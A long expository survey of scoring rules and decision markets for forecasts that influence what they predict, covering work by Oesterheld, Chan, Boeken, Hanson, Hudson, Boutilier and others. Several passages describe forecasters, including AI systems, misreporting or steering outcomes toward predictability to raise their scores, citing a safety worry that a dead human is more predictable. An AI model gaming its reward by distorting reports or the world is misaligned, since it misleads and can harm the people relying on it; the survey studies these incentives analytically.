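This accuracy requires stakes that vary enormously. With K at 30, the same small exaggeration is penalized about 150 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Reducing the permitted error from one percentage point to a tenth of one requires a K of 300, which raises the factor to about 5 × 10²¹. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could reasonably pay a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 but badly near 1/2.

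They also prove that this is unavoidable. Any proper rule that guarantees a small error must penalize the same misreport far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4.

These rules also don't make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. The exponential rule favours the highest one, so with K at 100 the bank-run system would report about 0.915, and the resulting chance would be about 0.909. Swapping the two outcomes in the rule makes it favour the lowest fixed point instead. An employer who wants the bank to survive could use the swapped rule, but would have to know in advance which outcome to encourage.

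### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, for any limit L on the report's influence, there is some size of error that no proper rule, however extreme, can rule out. When L is small, this error is at least proportional to L.

The difficulty is that with more than two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport the probabilities of some outcomes to change the chance of another. Suppose three candidates are running for election and the forecaster's stakes favour the first. It might shift some of its reported probability from the second candidate to the third if this would make voters rally to the first. With only two outcomes, the forecaster can't do this, because changing one probability also changes the other.

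The proof represents all possible reports as points in a triangle, with contour lines joining the honest reports that have equal expected scores. Moving a report along a contour line can benefit the forecaster if the actual probabilities shift in response towards higher expected scores. The line has to bend sharply for the loss from this move to be large compared with the possible gain. But if a contour line surrounds a circle in the middle of the triangle and touches it at some point, the line bends no more sharply there than the circle does. Oesterheld and colleagues build a response function around this part of the line and show that a substantial misreport then beats every report that is close to honest.

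In machine learning, developers can bring optimal and stable models closer by adding a penalty term to the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this for forecasts because the altered rule would be improper, rewarding misreporting even when the report had no influence on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for its estimated error. This requires more than an ordinary scoring rule, because estimating the error takes several outcomes.

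### Randomly generated worlds

To estimate the typical size of the errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 worlds, each with an event that had five possible outcomes. For each world, they drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome a forecaster could declare certain. Each distribution gave the actual probabilities of the outcomes after that report. A less confident report produced an average of the five distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. A computer then searched each world for the report with the best expected Brier score. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948.

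The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the ones that resulted, was 0.100. That is equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by about seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. Half of the errors were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

Errors tended to be larger when reports had more influence (correlation 0.31). They were somewhat more strongly correlated with the fixed point's distance from five equal probabilities (0.41). The second correlation fits the derivation, since under the Brier score a forecaster that considers all the outcomes equally likely has no stake in which one occurs.

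These averages depend heavily on how the worlds were generated. The published figures imply that L averaged about 0.56, so reports typically had a great deal of influence. Few forecasters can move an event's probability by close to half the change in their reports. The simulations show that substantial misreporting doesn't require a carefully constructed example, but they are a poor guide to its size in practice.

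### Forecasts that push the chance towards one half

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied events with two outcomes and compared different kinds of influence. In his "drift" model, the event has some probability before the forecast, and publishing the forecast moves it part of the way towards the reported number. The restaurant example is a case of this, with an initial probability of 0.3. Chan's formula for the optimal report under the Brier score gives 0.15 there, as the table did. (Without further penalties, it applies only if the forecast moves the probability less than halfway.)

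In his "reversion" model, confident forecasts make the event less predictable. For example, supporters of a candidate who is almost certain to win may not bother to vote. A forecast of 1/2 doesn't change the probability, and the closer a forecast is to 0 or 1, the further it moves the probability towards 1/2.

Suppose the candidate starts with a probability of 0.8. The only fixed point is about 0.73. Under the Brier score, the best report is about 0.68, which leaves the candidate with a 76% chance. The forecaster now understates the candidate's prospects, because a lower forecast keeps her supporters voting, which makes the election more predictable. An employer who knew that forecasters sometimes misreport, but not how the public would respond, couldn't tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

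Chan numerically compared three strictly proper rules, the log, Brier and spherical scores, and found that none was best in every case. Under reversion, the Brier and spherical scores kept reports closer to the initial probability than the log score did. Under drift, the best rule depended on the initial probability.

He also considered audits, which fine the forecaster in proportion to the squared gap between its report and the initial probability. In the restaurant example, a fine equal to the squared gap raises the best report from 0.15 to about 0.26, and a fine ten times larger raises it to about 0.29. But no such fine, however large, makes the honest report optimal, except in special cases such as an initial probability of 1/2. The fine for a small lie is even smaller than the lie, for the same reason that the lie reduces accuracy so little.

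Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audits. The forecaster then has no stake in the event and avoids the fine by telling the truth. The scheme depends on the auditor being able to detect a report that differs from the initial probability. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

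His definition of honesty also differs from that of Oesterheld and colleagues, because he compares the report with the probability before publication. This makes no difference under drift. Under reversion, a forecaster who reports the candidate's initial 0.8 counts as honest, but publishing that forecast lowers the candidate's chance to about 0.69. The fixed point of 0.73 would be more useful to a reader who wants to know who will win.

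### What the forecaster must know and do

All these results require a forecaster with beliefs about its own influence. A forecaster that is unsure how people will respond can average over the possibilities, but if its beliefs are wrong, misreporting may not improve its score. Suppose the restaurant's forecaster thinks the slope is 0.5 when it is really 0.3. It will report 0 and expect a score of −0.15, but it will average −0.21, the same as if it had reported truthfully.

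Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the employer, by contrast, doesn't know f, so they look for rules that work for any response function. An employer who knew f could compute the fixed points and compare them with the report.

The forecaster must also use its knowledge of f to improve its score, which it might not do. Suppose the restaurant's forecaster starts from 0.15 and keeps correcting its report to match the chance it would produce, as in the first election example. It moves to 0.255, then to 0.2865, and eventually to 0.3. It uses f at every step, but only to find the chance its report should match, so it ends up with the honest report and a lower expected score than it could have had. Some training methods adjust an AI system's reports in a similar way.

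## Proofs about forecasts used to choose between actions

The forecaster affected the restaurant's chance of closing because customers and suppliers reacted to the forecast. A newspaper could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a probability of closure for each possible reaction and so should stay correct whichever reaction it provokes.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a large wave of infections above 1/2. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing it always comes. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen, so no single number is correct. But the forecaster can say that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it, which is true whatever the officials do.

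This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If a frightening forecast also kept people at home without an order, the wave might not come even though officials did nothing. The forecaster would then have to condition on people's behaviour as well as on the order. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone.

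The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what he would order. A low forecast might lead him to pick a cheap dish, which he then doesn't enjoy. He could avoid this by asking about every dish on every menu.

Conditioning gives the forecaster a correct answer, but it doesn't give the forecaster a reason to report it.

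### A lie that nobody checks

A publisher can print one book this spring, either a novel or a memoir. An expert believes that the novel has a 0.5 chance of selling out its first printing and the memoir a 0.25 chance. The publisher asks for both probabilities, prints the book with the higher one and pays the expert the Brier score for that book. The other book is not printed, so nobody learns how it would have sold.

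If the expert is honest, the publisher prints the novel and the expert's expected score is −0.25. If the expert reports 0.2 for the novel and an honest 0.25 for the memoir, the publisher prints the memoir, which halves the publisher's chance of a success but raises the expert's expected score to −0.25 × 0.75 = −0.1875.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm used these probabilities with the log score in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their version, an honest report has an expected score of −0.69 and the lie has −0.56.

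Unlike the restaurant's forecaster, the publisher's expert loses no accuracy by misreporting, because the false forecast is about a book that never comes out. Every forecast the publisher can check is honest, so the expert's record would look perfect.

The Brier score creates this temptation only when the worse action is more predictable. If the two books had chances of 0.9 and 0.6, the better book would also be easier to predict, so the expert would do best by being honest.

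Othman and Sandholm proved that changing to another symmetric rule, one that treats success and failure alike, doesn't help a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast. Strictly proper symmetric rules fail because G, the expected score of an honest report, is strictly convex. Symmetry makes G equal at 0.25 and 0.75, so it must be lower at 0.5. The expert therefore always prefers an honest forecast of 0.25 to one of 0.5.

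Asymmetric rules can do better, but they still can't give the expert a strict incentive to report honestly on the book that isn't printed. If two experts disagree only about that book, any report that leads the publisher to print the other one has the same expected score for both experts.

If the principal decides in some other way, even the forecast for the chosen action may be false. Suppose a foundation funds an ambitious project whenever its forecast chance of success is at least 0.2, and otherwise funds a routine one. The true chances are 0.1 for the ambitious project and 0.5 for the routine one. If the expert reports honestly, the foundation funds the routine project and the expert's expected score is −0.25. If the expert instead reports 0.2 for the ambitious project, the foundation funds it and the expected score rises to −0.01 − 0.09 = −0.10. Boeken and colleagues prove that every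 ordinary scoring rule with any real incentive for accuracy fails in this way for some principal.

### Decision markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to get forecasts for decisions. A decision market has one prediction market for each action. In the version based on scoring rules, traders take turns changing a public forecast. Each trader eventually receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced, so she profits if she improves the forecast. The principal takes the action with the best final forecast and cancels all trades in the other markets.

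Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that the cancellations can leave a trader with no reward for correcting a forecast. In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast to 1/3, the company will invest in wind and cancel her trade, so she will earn nothing.

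She can do better by correcting the solar forecast and claiming that wind has no chance of profit. The company then invests in solar, and her expected gain under the Brier score is (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9.

Unlike the publisher's expert, who wanted a predictable book, she wants the company to choose the action that the market was most wrong about, because she is paid for her correction only if the company takes that action. The company gets an accurate forecast for solar but makes the worse of the two investments.

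### Taking every action sometimes

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the principal chooses an action at random, giving every action a nonzero probability. It then divides the score for the chosen action by the probability with which it chose that action.

Suppose the publisher prints the book with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other book 1% of the time. It multiplies the score by 100/99 when it prints the more promising book and by 100 when it prints the other. These multipliers exactly offset the probabilities, so the expert's expected score is the sum of the ordinary expected scores for the two books, and the expert no longer cares which book the publisher favours. Honest reports have an expected total of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. Reporting 0.2 for the novel lowers this by 0.3² = 0.09.

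Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to those graded less often.

They prove that a decision market can't strictly reward honesty unless every action has a positive probability of being chosen. There are exceptions for a single expert, but they are too rare to be of much use. The principal can make the probability as small as it likes and can wait until the forecasts are in to set it, but it must be willing to take an action that everyone now expects to go badly. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to this, and that they may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

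Small probabilities also make the payments extreme. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being taken, a forecast that would ordinarily score −0.25 scores −250,000 when the principal takes that action. An expert would need enough money or insurance to cover such a loss. The guarantee covers only one trade at a time, so someone who plans to trade again might still mislead the other traders and profit later by correcting them, as can happen in ordinary prediction markets.

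Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a decision market in which people trade securities instead of announcing probabilities. Traders have the same expected payoffs as in a decision market that uses scoring rules, but their actual payoffs may be distributed differently.

### Shares in the project

Chen and colleagues also suggest a simple alternative to the lottery. The publisher could offer the expert a percentage of its profits in return for a recommendation. The expert would then want the publisher to print the more profitable book.

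Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out which payments make an expert both recommend the best action and forecast its value honestly. They found that, apart from some degenerate cases, all such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. If the principal sells shares at gradually rising prices, the expert will keep buying until the next share costs more than the expert expects it to be worth, so the number bought shows how much the expert expects the project to yield.

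The tickets that make up the Brier score show how this would work for the publisher. With a credence of 0.25, the expert buys tickets that would pay 50 cents if the book sells out, but it would then owe a dollar, so a sellout would leave it worse off. If the publisher cancels the debt, the expert still buys the same number of tickets, but it now gains from a sellout and wants the publisher to print the book with the best chance of selling out.

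Cancelling the debt is the same as adding one point to the Brier score when a book sells out. An honest forecast of q then has an expected score of q², which is 0.25 for the novel and 0.0625 for the memoir, so the forecaster no longer gains by understating the novel's chance of selling out.

The forecaster with the rain bonus couldn't affect the weather, but the publisher's expert can affect which book comes out, and the bonus gives the expert a reason to use that influence in the publisher's favour. The expert chooses its report for the effects the report will have, and the scheme depends on this.

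Paying the expert in shares elicits less than a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value, but not about any other part of the forecast, such as the chance of a large loss. Suppose an expert could earn more by honestly describing a safe project than by honestly describing a gamble with the same expected profit. It would still earn more from the safe project if that project's expected profit were slightly lower, so it would recommend the worse project.

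When there are several experts, the principal must ensure that none of them profits from failure, so it can't let them bet against its project. It also can't pay them according to how much they change its mind. If the scheme has to work whatever the experts might know, even an expert whose information turns out to be worthless must expect a positive payment.

Hudson's main objection is that the principal must express what it wants as a number. A publisher can use its profits, but a government may find it much harder to say how much it values each possible result of a policy. The expert might also recommend an action that changes what the principal wants or its ability to report honestly how well things went.

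Boeken and colleagues show that a principal can get a fuller forecast if it knows that the best action beats every other by at least a certain margin. The principal pays the expert an amount equal to the principal's own payoff plus an accuracy score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh that margin. Suppose a sellout is worth one point to the publisher. The books then differ by 0.25 in expected value, and the publisher can safely deduct a fifth of the Brier penalty. The expert can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 if the publisher prints the novel and 0.25 − 0.0375 = 0.2125 if it prints the memoir.

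The same payment would fail if the second option were a reprint certain to earn 0.48. The expert would recommend the reprint, because 0.48 with a perfect accuracy score is better than 0.45. Boeken and colleagues think a large enough gap is plausible for some drastic choices, such as whether to perform a risky operation.

### Experts with interests of their own

Sometimes the expert already has a stake in the decision. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a company whose chief strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product. The company will develop the product if the chance of high demand exceeds a threshold. The division head may gain influence if it does, so she has a reason to exaggerate that chance. In this model the forecast affects the decision but not the demand.

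Suppose the threshold is 0.5, her credence is 0.4 and she values development at 0.2 points. An honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.24, and the company drops the product. Reporting just over 0.5 lowers her expected score to about −0.25 but gets the product developed, for a total of about −0.05.

Boutilier's solution is to deduct whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the officer takes 0.2 points from the division head whenever the company develops the product, the division head's total is the Brier score again, and she does best by being honest. If her gain also depends on how the product sells, the deduction must too. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

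Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal gives the expert an interest in the result. Boutilier's principal cancels an interest the expert already has, and to do that the principal must know what the decision is worth to the expert.

A small error in the deduction can allow a fairly large misreport. If development is worth 0.21 to the division head and the officer deducts only 0.2, the division head still gains 0.01 from development. Under the Brier score, misreporting by ten percentage points lowers her expected score by 0.01. She will therefore exaggerate whenever her credence is less than ten points below the threshold. Boutilier gives general bounds on such misreports and on the loss they cause the principal. The loss may be small even if the misreport is large, because the principal's options are almost equally good near the threshold.

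### Forecasters scored against each other

Hudson's solution requires at least two forecasters but no lottery and no shares. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's. Suppose the publisher prints a book with a chance q of selling out, after the two forecasters have reported p₁ and p₂ for it. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected payment is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

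The unpredictability term, q(1 − q), cancels out. A more predictable book would raise both forecasters' scores by the same amount, so neither gains by steering the publisher towards it.

When the forecasters disagree, the publisher in Hudson's main version takes the higher of the two forecasts for each book and prints the book with the highest number. Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for the novel and 0.25 for the memoir. The publisher prints the memoir, and both can expect a payment of zero. But if one of them reported 0.5 for the novel instead, the publisher would print the novel, and that forecaster could expect to win 0.3² = 0.09 from the other. A forecaster who overstates the memoir's chances by reporting 0.6 gets it printed but can expect to lose 0.35² = 0.1225 to an honest rival.

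The general proof is about equilibria, in which neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. An honest forecaster never expects to lose, because no other report on the same book has a better expected score. The two payments always add to zero, so in equilibrium both forecasters must expect zero. But if a false forecast led the publisher to choose the wrong book, or misstated the best book's chances, one of the forecasters could expect to gain by correcting it. So in every equilibrium the publisher prints the best book and has honest forecasts for it.

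Forecasts for the book the publisher doesn't print still go unscored. They can't be too far off, though, because a rival forecaster could profit by persuading the publisher to print that book. The publisher could enforce complete honesty by always printing a book that the forecasters disagree about, but then tiny errors would determine what it published.

With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules like these can work. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

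The method works for long lists of actions. The professor could split 1,000 possible lunches into two groups, ask which group contains the best one, and keep splitting the chosen group until one lunch is left. This takes about ten comparisons, and Hudson shows that the forecasters have no reason to lie at any stage.

The proof's main weakness is its assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, one of them may gain by steering the principal towards an action its rival misjudges, as the solar trader did. Suppose the memoir's true chance is 0.45, but only the first forecaster knows this and the second reports 0.1. Both know that the novel's chance is 0.5. If the first forecaster is honest, the publisher prints the novel and neither forecaster earns anything. If it reports 0.51 for the memoir, the publisher prints the memoir and the first forecaster can expect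 to earn 0.35² − 0.06², or about 0.12.

Hudson is less concerned about this when both forecasts come from the same AI model, and found no resulting dishonesty in training runs on a small artificial problem. The example suggests that the method is riskier with human experts, since people usually consult several experts to draw on their different knowledge.

### Paying only for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues' proposal to penalize only the estimated error also removes the unpredictability term, and it needs only one forecaster. Suppose a forecaster says that patients who receive a certain treatment will recover with probability p. The hospital treats two patients, whose recoveries don't affect each other. It subtracts p from each outcome, multiplies the two differences, and uses the product as the forecaster's penalty.

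If the true chance of recovery is q, each gap averages q − p, so their product averages (q − p)². This is the Brier loss without the unpredictability term. For example, a forecaster who reports 0.5 loses 0.25 if both patients recover or neither does, and gains 0.25 if only one recovers. If 0.5 is correct, the gains and losses average zero.

With n patients, the charge is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

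where r is the proportion who recovered. More patients make the charge less erratic, but two are enough to make honesty optimal on average. If the forecast covers several treatments, the hospital needs at least two patients for each treatment it uses.

This method also works for forecasts that aren't conditional, as long as a correct one exists. Suppose a newspaper published the same forecast for many similar restaurants, and each responded in the same way. Penalising the estimated error would make the honest forecast of 0.30 the best report, whereas under the Brier score the best report was 0.15. The method wouldn't help to forecast a single bank run.

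The charge gives the forecaster no reason to steer the hospital towards a predictable treatment or a good one. A forecaster who gives a falsely low forecast for the better treatment pays nothing on average if the hospital then uses only the other treatment, for which the forecast is honest. To penalize the lie, the hospital would have to give each treatment to some of its patients. Chen and colleagues require the same of their principal, but the hospital, unlike the principal, doesn't need to know the probability with which it assigned each treatment.

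A forecaster who learns from such data has an easier task than the pollster who kept correcting her forecast, because changing the forecast does not change the recovery rate for each treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every action keeps some chance of being taken, fitting the forecasts to the data once is enough to make them correct.

### What conditional prices measure

Boeken and colleagues assume that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. In practice, a principal may act on information that the forecasters don't have and that also bears on the outcome. This problem led to a dispute in 2025 about futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let decision markets choose policies. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that prices in such markets reflect the correlation between decisions and outcomes rather than what the decisions cause.

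For example, suppose that dismissing a company's chief executive would add $5 to its share price whatever else happened. The board will see the accounts before it decides, and traders expect it to dismiss him if they are bad and keep him if they are good. If the accounts are bad, the shares would be worth $65 if he were dismissed and $60 if he stayed. If the accounts are good, the shares would be worth $105 if he were dismissed and $100 if he stayed.

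The market will therefore price the shares at $65 if he goes and $100 if he stays. A board that took the difference to be the effect of dismissing him would think dismissal costs shareholders $35 a share, when it would actually gain them $5.

Others had made this objection before. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the pseudonymous writer Anders_H, illustrated it with an imaginary election in which a geopolitical event distorts the prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes decision markets as following a form of evidential decision theory, since they favour decisions that are correlated with good results even if the decisions don't cause those results. Hanson's slides for the talk *Conditional Markets* also list "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties.

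In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that prices would be biased in cases like Dynomight's. He attributed the bias to new information arriving after the market sets a price but before someone decides. He thought principals could usually avoid this. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommended making clear when the decision will happen, and either telling traders what the decision maker knows or letting insiders trade. If the board published the accounts before trading began, both prices would reflect them and would differ by $5.

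These remedies work only if the board has no other private information, and traders can't easily check whether it does. This supports Dynomight's view that a conditional price is not, by itself, an estimate of an effect. Dynomight accepts that there are ways to make markets measure effects, but considers them painful.

Randomizing removes the bias even if the board doesn't disclose what it knows. Hanson suggests rolling two dice before a decision and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide. Traders can then bet on the share price after each result of the toss, and the toss doesn't depend on the accounts. But the board would have to be willing to let a coin toss decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and each bet would count in only one of every 72 decisions on average.

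## Caring about the score and caring about the outcome

Most of these payment schemes assume a forecaster that wants the largest payment. But a forecaster might state its belief regardless of the payment, or it might care about the outcome for its own sake. All three kinds of forecaster can give the same report, sometimes even when the report affects the outcome.

### Three forecasters and one restaurant

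Suppose three forecasters apply to the newspaper that predicts whether a restaurant will close. If the newspaper prints p, the chance of closure is again 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3), so 0.30 is the only forecast that stays correct once readers have seen it. The honest forecaster always prints the forecast that will stay correct. The score-seeker prints whichever forecast has the best expected Brier score. The rival, who owns the restaurant across the street, also earns the Brier score, but a closure is worth an extra 0.4 points to her.

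They would print these forecasts:

| Forecaster | Readers ignore the forecast, chance 0.30 | Readers react, correct forecast 0.30 | Readers react, correct forecast 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Score-seeker | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.675 |
| Rival | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.825 |

When readers ignore the forecast, nobody gains by misreporting. When they react to it, the score-seeker understates the risk of closure, because a forecaster who reports 0.30 scores 0.4 points less if the restaurant closes than if it survives. The rival has the same reason to keep the restaurant open, but closure is also worth exactly 0.4 points to her, so the two interests cancel out and she reports the correct probability.

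An editor who checked only restaurants like this one would find no fault with her. At a second restaurant, readers react just as strongly, but the correct forecast is 0.60. Her interests in the score and in her own business now both favour closure instead of cancelling out, so she exaggerates by more than 20 percentage points. If a closure were worth 3 points to her, she would also print a forecast of 1 for the first restaurant, which would raise its chance of closing to 51%.

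### A taste for predictable worlds

Suppose a forecaster can influence an event by some other means before it reports. The honest forecaster has no reason to use this power, and the rival would use it to close the restaurant. How the score-seeker would use it depends on the unpredictability term, −q(1 − q).

With a 0.7 chance of rain, the score-seeker expects a score of −0.21. It would give up as much as 0.21 points to make rain either certain or impossible. If it could move the chance by only ten percentage points, it would move it up, since its expected score is −0.16 at 0.8 and −0.24 at 0.6. Starting from 0.5, it gains equally in either direction. The first percentage point adds only 0.0001 to its expected score, but each further percentage point in the same direction adds more than the last, so its incentive to continue grows.

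The effect is larger when there are more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a version of the Brier score in which a perfect forecast earns 1. An honest forecast of ten equally likely outcomes then earns 0.1 on average. If the best action for the principal leads to one of those ten outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, an expert rewarded this way will recommend the second action, because its outcome can be forecast perfectly.

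Hudson writes that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores to more extreme distributions, and mentions an extreme worry from earlier work on AI safety, that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one. The claim about scores holds for the Brier score and other symmetric rules, but under the exponential rule that made honesty nearly optimal, a score-seeker would want to push the chance towards 1 and never towards 0. Still, no strictly proper rule makes a score-seeker indifferent to the world, because the curve G is never flat.

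### The stake left after reporting

Filing a report changes what the score-seeker wants. After it reports a probability of p, its Brier score will be 2p − 1 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't. If it reports 0.9, it will score −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.8 points. If it reports 0.1, it will score 0.8 points higher if the event doesn't happen, and if it reports 0.5, its score will be the same either way.

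Before reporting a 0.7 probability of rain, the score-seeker would have been equally happy with certain rain or a certain dry day. After reporting, certain rain would raise its expected score from −0.21 to −0.09, while a certain dry day would lower it to −0.49. It therefore now prefers rain, but only for the sake of its score.

The log score creates larger stakes than the Brier score. Its two possible payments differ by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a report of 0.9 and 4.6 for a report of 0.99, and has no upper limit. Under the Brier score, the difference never exceeds 1.

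A forecaster that cares about its score has no need to lie if it can affect the outcome separately from its report. Suppose an employee's project has a 0.6 chance of meeting its deadline. If she does nothing unusual and reports 0.6, her expected score is −0.24. If she quietly delays the work until the chance is 0.1 and reports 0.1, her expected score is −0.09. Her report is honest, but she has made the project likely to be late in order to improve her score. The score-seeker in the restaurant example had to misreport because the printed number was its only way to affect the restaurant.

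*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies the extreme case, in which people predict their own actions. A company asks a worker for the probability that she will take a photograph tomorrow in the daytime rather than at night, and rewards her according to a scoring rule. She also has preferences that depend on the weather. Daytime work is worth 10 to her if it is sunny, 5 if it is cloudy and 0 if it rains, while night work is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

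On a cloudy day she doesn't mind when she works, so she might plan to toss a coin and report 0.8 for daytime. But under one of their rules, the spherical score with a maximum of 5, she would then score 4.85 for working in the daytime and 1.21 for working at night, so when a cloudy day came she would no longer want to toss the coin. She would do better to plan to work in the daytime whenever it isn't raining and report 0.9.

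Oka and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a worker who finds her best combination of plan and report will always report honestly and then want to do what she said. Whatever her plan, her best report is the true probability that the plan produces. If the rule isn't strictly proper, some workers will do best with a report that their own behaviour contradicts.

The reward can still change what she does. If night work in the rain were worth only 3 to her, she would expect 12.83 from the same plan. By promising to work in the daytime whatever the weather, she could expect 8 from the work and the full reward of 5, for a total of 13. Because being predictable earns her more, she would then go out in the rain at a time she dislikes. Oka and colleagues note that such losses can't exceed the maximum reward, so an employer can limit them by keeping the reward small.

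### Paying people who can sabotage

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) work out which proper scoring rules never make it profitable for forecasters to harm the principal. They call mechanisms with this property principal-aligned. In their examples of the problem, a market on whether there will be a terrorist attack might encourage one, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully might encourage sabotage.

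This is easy to arrange for a single forecaster and a yes-or-no event. The forecaster must never score worse when the good outcome occurs than when it doesn't. Adding one point for success to the Brier score raises the stake from 2p − 1 to 2p, which is never negative. The same bonus made the publisher's expert want the better book.

Giving forecasters a stake in success gets expensive when there are many of them. A market based on the Brier score pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. These payments mostly cancel, so a market that starts at 0.5 costs the company at most 0.25 points, however many people trade. But a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up one point better off if the product fails than if it succeeds. To make sure no trade leaves a trader better off if the product fails, the company could promise each trader 2 points for success. A successful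 product would then cost it an extra 20 points with ten traders and 200 with a hundred.

Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one that ignores sabotage. They find a similar overpayment when the mechanism's designer is uncertain about what the principal wants or when forecasters can take only some actions.

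The comparison needs a minimum standard of incentive, because a company that paid nobody would encourage no sabotage. Under the definition as corrected in an erratum to the paper, a scoring rule provides an incentive of c if, for every number a lazy forecaster might always report, there is some true probability at which an honest report would earn at least c more. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because a forecaster who always says 0.5 loses 0.25 when the event is certain.

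Ordinary wages may make such payments unnecessary. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and also trade on whether it will succeed. In each round they choose whether to work hard, and hard work brings them a net cost or a net reward outside the market. If this cost or reward lies within a suitable range, both employees report honestly and work exactly as hard as they would have without a market. If hard work and loafing are equally attractive, the market can lead them to loaf and misreport.

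Roughly, an employee's gain from loafing is their stake multiplied by their influence on the outcome. If loafing lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, even the largest possible stake in a Brier market, 2 points, makes loafing worth only 0.1 points. An employee who would lose more than that in wages has no reason to loaf. This is reassuring for a large project with small bets, but much less so if one employee can delay the whole project, for example by misplacing a file. Di and colleagues also assume that each employee expects the other to think only about the current trade, which makes it easier for them to interpret each other's forecasts.

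### Outside stakes and risk aversion

The rival's interest in the restaurant, like the rain bonus, changed nothing as long as her report did not influence the outcome. Both results assume that the forecaster values every extra point equally.

Most people don't value every dollar equally, so a scoring rule can distort their reports even without a side bet. Suppose an employer pays $1 minus the Brier loss, and a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain values money by its square root. An honest report pays 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.65 pays about 88 cents or 58 cents. Her best report is about 0.65, because she values an extra cent more when the payment is low, and she gives up only three cents if it rains to gain nearly seven if it doesn't. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that,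 for some specific utility functions, risk aversion pulls Brier-scored reports towards equal probabilities and a liking for risk makes them more extreme.

De Finetti's answer to this problem was to keep the payments small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the forecaster's fortune, apart from these payments, must also be independent of the event.

Suppose a farmer will have $400,000 after a wet season and $100,000 after a dry one, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. An extra cent is then worth twice as much to her after a dry season as after a wet one. If her credence in a wet season is 0.7, she reports 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. Making the payments smaller doesn't remove this distortion, because it comes from the difference in her wealth between the two seasons.

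Kadane and Winkler's longer paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, compares scoring rules with promissory notes and with lotteries. If someone's utility isn't linear in money but she has no other stake in the event, lotteries still reveal her credence, while the other two methods do so only as the payments approach zero. If she does have another stake, all three can fail to reveal it.

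Their most extreme results involve a market at equilibrium. Suppose the farmer can buy and sell tickets for 50 cents each, and each ticket pays a dollar if the season is wet. She will trade until one more ticket is worth 50 cents to her. At that point she will report 0.5 under a scoring rule with tiny payments, and so will a neighbour with a credence of 0.9 who has traded the same way. The reports then reveal the market price but not what either of them believes.

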